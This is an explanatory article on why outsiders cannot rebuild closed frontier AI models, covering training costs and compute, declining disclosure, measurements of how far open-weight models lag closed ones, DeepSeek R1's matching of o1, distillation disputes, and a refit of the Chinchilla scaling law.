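# Can outsiders reproduce what closed frontier AI models do, and how can they judge AI progress if not?

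## Why can outsiders not rebuild a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Nearly all of them now come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their models but keep the underlying files, the training data and most of the methods private. These companies are also the main source of claims about what the models can do and how far the approach can go, such as that a new model solves a certain share of a hard exam or that a larger training run produced a better model than a smaller one. In most sciences a skeptic could try to repeat the experiment, but repeating a frontier training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require a recipe that the companies have not published.

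How much this matters depends on the claim. Anyone who can use a model can test whether it can do a task. But finding out why it can, or whether ten times the computation would make it better, requires training models, probably very large ones.

### From raw text to a product

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Anyone who has the weights file and the code to run it has a copy of the model.

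Building a frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer sets the network's weights at random, then runs batches of text through it. After each batch, the developer compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make those tokens slightly more likely. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

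Developers follow the process by watching the pretraining loss (or log-perplexity), the average error on text that the model did not train on. For N tokens of such text,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token | the tokens before it).

A model that always gave the true next token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the probability were one in ten, the loss would be 2.30. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

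Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. For a standard network the usual rule of thumb is 6 × weights × tokens: two operations per weight to make each prediction, and about four more to work out the adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. (Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

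A pretrained model continues text, but it needs post-training to reliably answer questions and follow instructions. The developer trains it further on example conversations and on judgments about which of two answers is better. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming with checkable answers, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The long reasoning that current models produce before they answer comes largely from this stage.

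The last part is the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, retries and budgets around the finished model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list hidden instructions, output filters, web search and concealed reasoning steps among the things that may sit between a user and a commercial model. Someone who tests the product is testing the model and harness together, so they cannot tell how much of a good answer is due to the model.

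### How open is open?

Michaelov and colleagues define a closed model as one that, from the user's side, takes in text, runs a hidden procedure, and returns text. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model and see the full list of probabilities behind each answer, but not how the weights were produced. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

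Few notable models are fully open. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, using a database that the research institute Epoch AI curates by hand. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of them, and released it under an open-source license for four. The most common form of release, used for 45 models, was access through an API, a paid connection for other people's software. So even developers who publish a model's weights usually don't release its training code.

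### Rebuild, match or re-test

People use "reproduction" for at least three different activities, and they tend to switch between them when arguing about closed models. Grok 4 can illustrate the differences. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released it in July 2025 with high benchmark scores, and credited much of the improvement to reinforcement learning on a scale close to that of pretraining.

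An outsider can re-test Grok 4 by giving it the same benchmark questions xAI used. If the scores match xAI's, the company reported them correctly, at least for that version of the model and that test harness. The re-test doesn't explain why the model gets those scores.

Even this modest check fails more often than it should, because companies update their models, sometimes unannounced, and retire old ones. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model on which nearly a hundred research papers relied. Changes between versions are also easy to misread. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognize prime numbers. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, scores on this test shifted by as much as 60% within three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor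 pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that had only switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a check of 85 software engineering conference papers from 2024 that centered on language models. Eighteen had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. The researchers were at fault for at least the thirteen incomplete packages, so closed models don't explain the whole failure.

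In a capability match, by contrast, another developer reaches the same scores by its own method. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a fully open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. That is good evidence that the abilities behind those benchmarks are real and do not require a model of Grok 4's size. It does not test xAI's explanation of its own success, because what worked for Olmo does not show what mattered for Grok 4. Stanford HAI credits Olmo's results to careful pruning and curation of the data alone, which seems too strong because Olmo's developers also used reinforcement learning. But outsiders can at least test whether an ingredient mattered for Olmo by removing it and training the model again.

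Rebuilding Grok 4 would mean training it again from xAI's recipe. Success would confirm that the recipe yields the capability. More usefully, the rebuilder could then change one part of the recipe, such as running a tenth of the reinforcement learning, to test whether xAI was right about what produced the capability. Claims about the limits of scaling need the same kind of test, because they concern what happens to a model when its developer adds more compute or data and keeps the rest the same. For the largest models, only the developer can run that comparison.

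### The price of one run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (the H100 is an Nvidia processor that the field uses as a standard unit of computing). That would cost about $490 million at rental prices of around $2 an hour. Training also used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These figures are rough because xAI's public statements are vague. Epoch AI extrapolated from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up.

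Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times GPT-3's, and lists it as the largest known. Larger runs may exist, since several leading companies no longer publish the figures needed to estimate their compute. Epoch AI also finds that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that held for one more year after Grok 4, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Costs have risen more slowly because chips get cheaper per operation. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, after inflation.

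*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the general name for such processors) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. Four H100s running day and night for a year provide 4 × 8,760 = 35,040 GPU-hours, so 246 million GPU-hours would take them about 7,000 years.

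This probably overstates academics' computing power, since many of their chips are older and slower than an H100. Of the papers at leading language-processing conferences that reported a GPU count in 2025, 36% used one or two GPUs and only 12% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). The typical project is small in other ways too. Researchers who answered the survey in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reported a median of four contributors and an average of about five months' work.

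Pooling resources helps less than one would hope. According to the latest figure in Allen and Taufer, a US computing department at the 90th percentile of those that grant doctorates spends $45.5 million a year on research. It would take almost eleven years of that spending to pay for one Grok 4. The US National Science Foundation's September 2026 award of $35 million for a center to run a national AI research resource would cover about 7% of the cost.

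The companies have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates, in H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The error bars are wide, and Google DeepMind's run from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's whole fleet could have done the computation used to train Grok 4 in about six days, though roughly half of the fleet was serving users.

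Repeating such a run in 100 days would take roughly 100,000 H100s doing nothing else. All five of these labs have several times that number. The list is not exhaustive, and it leaves out the large Chinese developers and the cloud companies that own chips and rent them out. So at least five organizations could repeat the run, but probably not many more than ten. The cost of entry is also rising. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023. That money covers serving customers as well as training, so it is not the price of a model, but it indicates the size of company that now competes.

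### What half a billion dollars would not buy

Even if a government or a group of universities put up the money to rent the chips, they could not rebuild Grok 4 or any other closed model, because they would not know what to run on those chips.

The first obstacle is data. Anyone can download a large crawl of the web, but each company filters its crawl by private rules and adds material that outsiders cannot get, such as licensed archives, conversations with its users and text that its earlier models generated. The practice problems and human ratings used in post-training are also private. Outsiders who fill these gaps with their best guesses may end up with an excellent model, but they will have tried to match the original's capabilities rather than rebuilt it.

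Outsiders also lack details of the methods, such as the network's design, the schedule for adjusting its weights, the order of the training data, and how reinforcement learning rewards answers. Some of these details get out through papers, rumors and people changing jobs, but never the complete method.

Engineering skill is harder to see from outside, but one can put a price on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a simple formula:

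cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a team achieves while thousands of chips exchange results, wait for one another and break down. An H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual precision. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours) imply a utilization of about 57%, which is high and may partly reflect errors in either estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies using a version of the chip with slower networking. At $2 per chip-hour, the same computation would cost about $800 million at 35% utilization and $1.9 billion at 15%. A newcomer who knew the full recipe could easily pay two or three times what xAI paid.

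Very few groups have published a detailed record of a large training run. Meta released one in 2022, the team's logbook for OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. Hardware failures alone forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the loss rose sharply, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training with smaller updates to the model's weights. The run used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4's.

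Developers also spend heavily on runs that never lead to a product. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Stock-market filings allow the same calculation for two Chinese developers, whose final runs accounted for 12% (Z.ai) and 23% (MiniMax) of their research compute spending. If a tenth is typical, a $490 million final run would come with roughly $4 billion of other research compute. The comparison is loose, because chips sit idle more during experiments, so each dollar buys fewer operations. Still, much of a final recipe reflects what failed in earlier experiments, and published papers seldom report those failures.

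The same numbers explain why matching a model can be so much cheaper than developing the original. A follower who knows that something works can skip most of the search. It can also train on the leader's outputs (distillation); Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. They expected followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax does seem to, but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models. With only three companies in the sample, they call the evidence inconclusive. Followers do catch up, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the closed frontier in the first part of 2026.

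### How the details went missing

This secrecy developed over time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, gave the number of layers, batch sizes and learning rates for eight models of increasing size, the total compute, and a table of the training data with each source's weight in the mix. It identified two of the sources, both collections of books, only as Books1 and Books2, and OpenAI did not release the models' weights. But a well-funded team could still work from the paper. Meta did so to build OPT-175B, which was roughly comparable to GPT-3, though Meta had to assemble its own training data.

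The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 broke with this. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the same broad type of network as GPT-3. It said it had pretrained the model on public and licensed data, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. The report included pages of exam results, but OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training compute, or further details of how it built the dataset and trained the model, citing competition and safety.

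Other companies followed, and the system card, the document that now accompanies a major release, takes much the same form. It can run to hundreds of pages, mostly test scores and assessments of dangerous abilities and misbehavior. Its description of training is usually a few general sentences about the kinds of data used and a cutoff date for the data. Stanford HAI found that several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the Stanford report.

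Outsiders now have to estimate the training compute that companies used to publish. If Epoch AI knows the hardware and the length of a run, or the size of the model and its data, it can calculate the compute fairly directly. If it knows neither, it sometimes estimates compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is public. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Claude 3 Opus (1.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) this way and marks both figures as low-precision. The method is reasonable for filling in a database, but it causes a problem for anyone who plots benchmark scores against training compute to see whether more compute still brings better models. For these entries, the comparison is partly circular because the compute figures were themselves estimated from benchmark scores.

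## How soon do other developers match a closed model?

Developers who try to match a closed model's scores without knowing how it was made usually succeed within a year. Rival companies with closed models of their own often do so first. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13, 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was six weeks old. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the two tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmark scores into one scale. But outsiders cannot examine a rival's closed model either. Most studies therefore measure how long it takes an open-weight model, which anyone can run, test and modify, to reach the same level.

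### Counting the months

An open-weight model's lag is its release date minus the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies this rule to the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from the results of difficult tests. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in early March, was the first closed model to reach 51, so the lag was 3.4 months.

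By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so GLM-5.2 was nine points behind as well as 3.4 months behind. Converting one gap into the other requires knowing how fast the closed models were improving, and they had climbed from 51 to 60 in about three months. If they had gained only one point in that time, GLM-5.2 would still have been 3.4 months behind, but only slightly less capable.

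Also, the lag can be measured only after open-weight models catch up, so nobody could know in June how long they would need to reach 60.

The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different Artificial Analysis index that puts old and new models on a common scale. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was level with Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The lag is 52 days if Kimi's release is dated to October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

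### Three months or ten?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag on the ECI had averaged three months, or about seven points, since January 2023. For early 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or eight points. The extra month is weak evidence of a widening gap because the two averages cover such different periods.

The four-month figure also depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of these refits. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, just below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. It could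 still count as having caught up under this rule, because the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores.

When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The eight-point gap suggests a similar lag. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. If catching up means scoring as high, six or seven months seems a fairer reading of the ECI evidence than four.

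Researchers estimate the lag separately for hacking skills, because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with today's best abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

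AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls for lack of hacking skill or for lack of persistence. Its headline range seems to understate how far the other open-weight model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, lags behind. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking even at release.

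Three months later, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for the same kind of skill, at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI limited to security tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). But Barry counted back from October, while AISI counted from the open-weight model's release. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counted from the end of August, the lag is about four to six months, close to AISI's estimate.

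Lags can differ even for a single model counted from a single date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, science, programming and security. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
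|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, security tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |

### Tests that developers can see

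Part of the disagreement comes from whether developers could see the test questions in advance. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared nine whose questions are public with eight whose questions are mostly private. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. Across about 110 such lags, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the mostly private ones.

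The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to public tests, or are less careful to keep test questions out of the training data, a problem known as contamination. CAISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2. It scored 75% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but 42% to 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Z.ai, its developer, had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

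Tuning may not explain the whole difference. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer than it was. When a benchmark lacked results for an important model, the researchers had to judge which comparisons were fair. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first round of these judgments, and the researchers overruled some of them.

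Still, the lag on a task no developer has practiced for is probably closer to the private figure than to the public one. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on an unusual test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### How DeepSeek matched o1

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1 matching OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released a first version of o1, called o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. The model wrote out long reasoning before it answered, an ability OpenAI credited to large-scale reinforcement learning. The full o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI published two charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning, but it left the numbers off the compute axes.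 It also withheld the algorithm and the training problems, and showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

Outsiders guessed at elaborate methods, such as training a second model to grade each reasoning step or searching through a tree of possible next steps. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a simpler method.

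DeepSeek started from V3, a model it had already pretrained, and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. A program then gave each answer a reward, r, mainly for being correct. DeepSeek compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

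Training made the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

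DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no examples of long reasoning to imitate. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check earlier steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched languages in the middle of an answer. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added 200,000 other examples. It then retrained the base model on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek also tried step-by-step grading and tree search, but reported that it couldn't get either to work at scale.

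DeepSeek kept its training data and code private, so outsiders could not rebuild R1 exactly. But they knew enough to test R1's central idea, and within weeks other groups had used similar reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of much smaller open-weight models.

It is less clear that R1 had caught up with o1 outside mathematics. Raschka's index gives a lag of 130 days, the time from o1-preview to R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined several reasoning benchmarks of the period in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and found R1 12 points short. On their measure, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of deliberately unfamiliar machine-learning tasks. Even the updated R1 fell short of o1 on these tasks, and no open-weight model had caught up eleven months after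 o1-preview. Exam mathematics was close to what DeepSeek had trained R1 to do, so the weaker results elsewhere may be another case of the public-private difference.

The longer trend is also in dispute. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each beginning with a closed model, and find that the time open-weight models took to catch up with that model roughly halved from one period to the next. In the latest period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and the latest figure depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the opposite trend: the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

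### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka puts it 95 days behind the closed frontier at release. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 could score higher than Claude Fable 5, then less than two months old, on their tests for AI agents. They still preferred Fable 5 for their own work. They explained that Anthropic had built better software around its model, and that developers can easily raise a score on a public benchmark by training on practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's.

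Kimi K3 is further behind in security tests. AISI and CAISI tested it jointly and found it better than GLM-5.2 but significantly weaker than the newest closed models, according to Aspen Digital. One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The most severe outcome is running arbitrary code on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

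Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October model, is a further post-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At launch it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). New closed models had come out in the meantime. Scores from different months are not always comparable, because Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests from time to time. This is presumably why Fable 5 scored 60 in June and its successor scored 53 in October.

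A released model may also be weaker than its developer could have made it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A long lag for K3.1 Pro on security tests would be partly due to that choice.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may help explain how other developers follow closed models so quickly. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. If so, Z.ai improved on its two-month-old model without another pretraining run.

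### Does a match confirm the original claim?

When a second developer reaches the same score, the first company's result seems less likely to be a fluke or a product of its own harness. But as with Olmo and Grok 4, matching the score doesn't show whether the first company's recipe works as described.

R1 is close to the best case, because DeepSeek published its method and outsiders tested parts of it. R1 showed that reinforcement learning on checkable problems is enough to produce long reasoning and large gains in mathematics, which makes OpenAI's account of o1 easier to believe. But OpenAI may have succeeded with step-by-step grading, which DeepSeek tried without success. R1 also provided no check on OpenAI's charts of how o1's accuracy changed with compute. Developers of later matches often publish less. Maier points out that Moonshot released a launch post for K3.1 Pro rather than a technical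 report, and only outlined how it had scaled up reinforcement learning.

When other developers don't match a closed model, that is also hard to interpret. Open-weight models failed to reach o1's level on WeirdML, but this was no reason to doubt o1's score, which anyone with paid access could re-test. Other developers may have had fewer chips or different priorities.

Distillation complicates the comparison, because a developer that trains on a closed model's answers may have learned the ability from that model. In DeepSeek's paper, a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on the 800,000 examples the company had assembled for R1. A Qwen model of the same size reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly. A match achieved through distillation is good evidence that the original model had the ability,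 since the copy learned from its answers, but poor evidence that anyone could have reached that level independently.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out, and repeated the accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and most of the rest to MiniMax.

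DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek said that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained text written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such text on purpose. Copying o1's reasoning directly would also have been hard, because OpenAI hid it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, responded to Anthropic's figures by saying that 150,000 exchanges were too few to have made much difference to DeepSeek's models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) addresses whether GLM-5.3's results were real, and says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at what it does.

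The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Claude data helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 would be less than a fifth of the examples it used to teach the Qwen model. They could have helped a good deal if DeepSeek had chosen them to teach one skill, but very little if they were scattered across topics. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without the Claude data, and only the accused companies could do that.

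All of these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, which can come months after its developer finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They treat Mythos as the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5, and estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, Fable 5's public release came 114 days later. Raschka finds that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release. Counted from mid-February, Ergo's lag would be more than nine months. Amazon presumably also had Ergo for some time before releasing it, so the gap between when the two companies finished their models could be somewhat shorter.

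## What can small training runs show about the limits of scaling?

Testing whether scaling is about to hit a limit would take training runs larger than any done so far. Outsiders can't afford even the largest existing runs, but they can train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it. AI companies plan their own large runs this way. Done carefully, the method can predict the pretraining loss of a model that takes hundreds of times more compute. It is much less reliable for finding where the curve levels off, and predicting the loss is not enough to predict which tasks the larger model will be able to do.

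### The formula and its floor

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants to be estimated. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training. Both terms shrink toward zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor.

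Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using fewer tokens. The scaling law predicts loss from N and D, so it also gives the split with the lowest loss.

To fit the formula, researchers guess its five constants and compute the loss it predicts for each run. A program then adjusts the constants to bring the predictions closer to the measured losses. It uses an error measure called the Huber loss, which limits how much a few odd runs can affect the fit. Because the program can stop at a poor fit, researchers start it from many guesses and keep the best result.

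A claim about the limits of scaling is largely a claim about E, the floor that the loss approaches. If today's models are already close to E, more compute can hardly lower the loss further. No run reaches E, so researchers have to infer it from how the loss curve bends, and over a range of small runs it bends only slightly. A low floor that the loss approaches slowly can produce almost the same measurements as a higher floor that it approaches faster. E also depends on the test text and how it is split into tokens, so it is the floor for one kind of text, not for AI in general.

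### Checking Chinchilla from a picture

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The comparison tested a real extrapolation, since Chinchilla used about 200 times as much compute as the largest budget at which they had compared models of different sizes.

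They had estimated the best split in three ways, and the formula was the third. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate that part without having DeepMind's data. The original paper included a chart with one dot for each run. A dot's position showed the model's size and compute, and its color showed the loss. The replicators, who worked at Epoch AI, read the positions and colors out of the chart's image file and converted them back into numbers, with losses accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 240 usable runs, and fitting the same formula to these gave different constants:

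- DeepMind: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849
- Refit: L = 1.8172 + 482.0/N^0.3478 + 2085.4/D^0.3658

DeepMind's error bars were also implausibly narrow. They put the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors then explained that the fitting code had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The published paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data term by about 13%.

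The table shows the losses these constants predict.

| Model | Training compute | DeepMind, rounded as published | DeepMind, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10^13 parameters, 10^15 tokens | 6 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
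| No limit on either (E) | – | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

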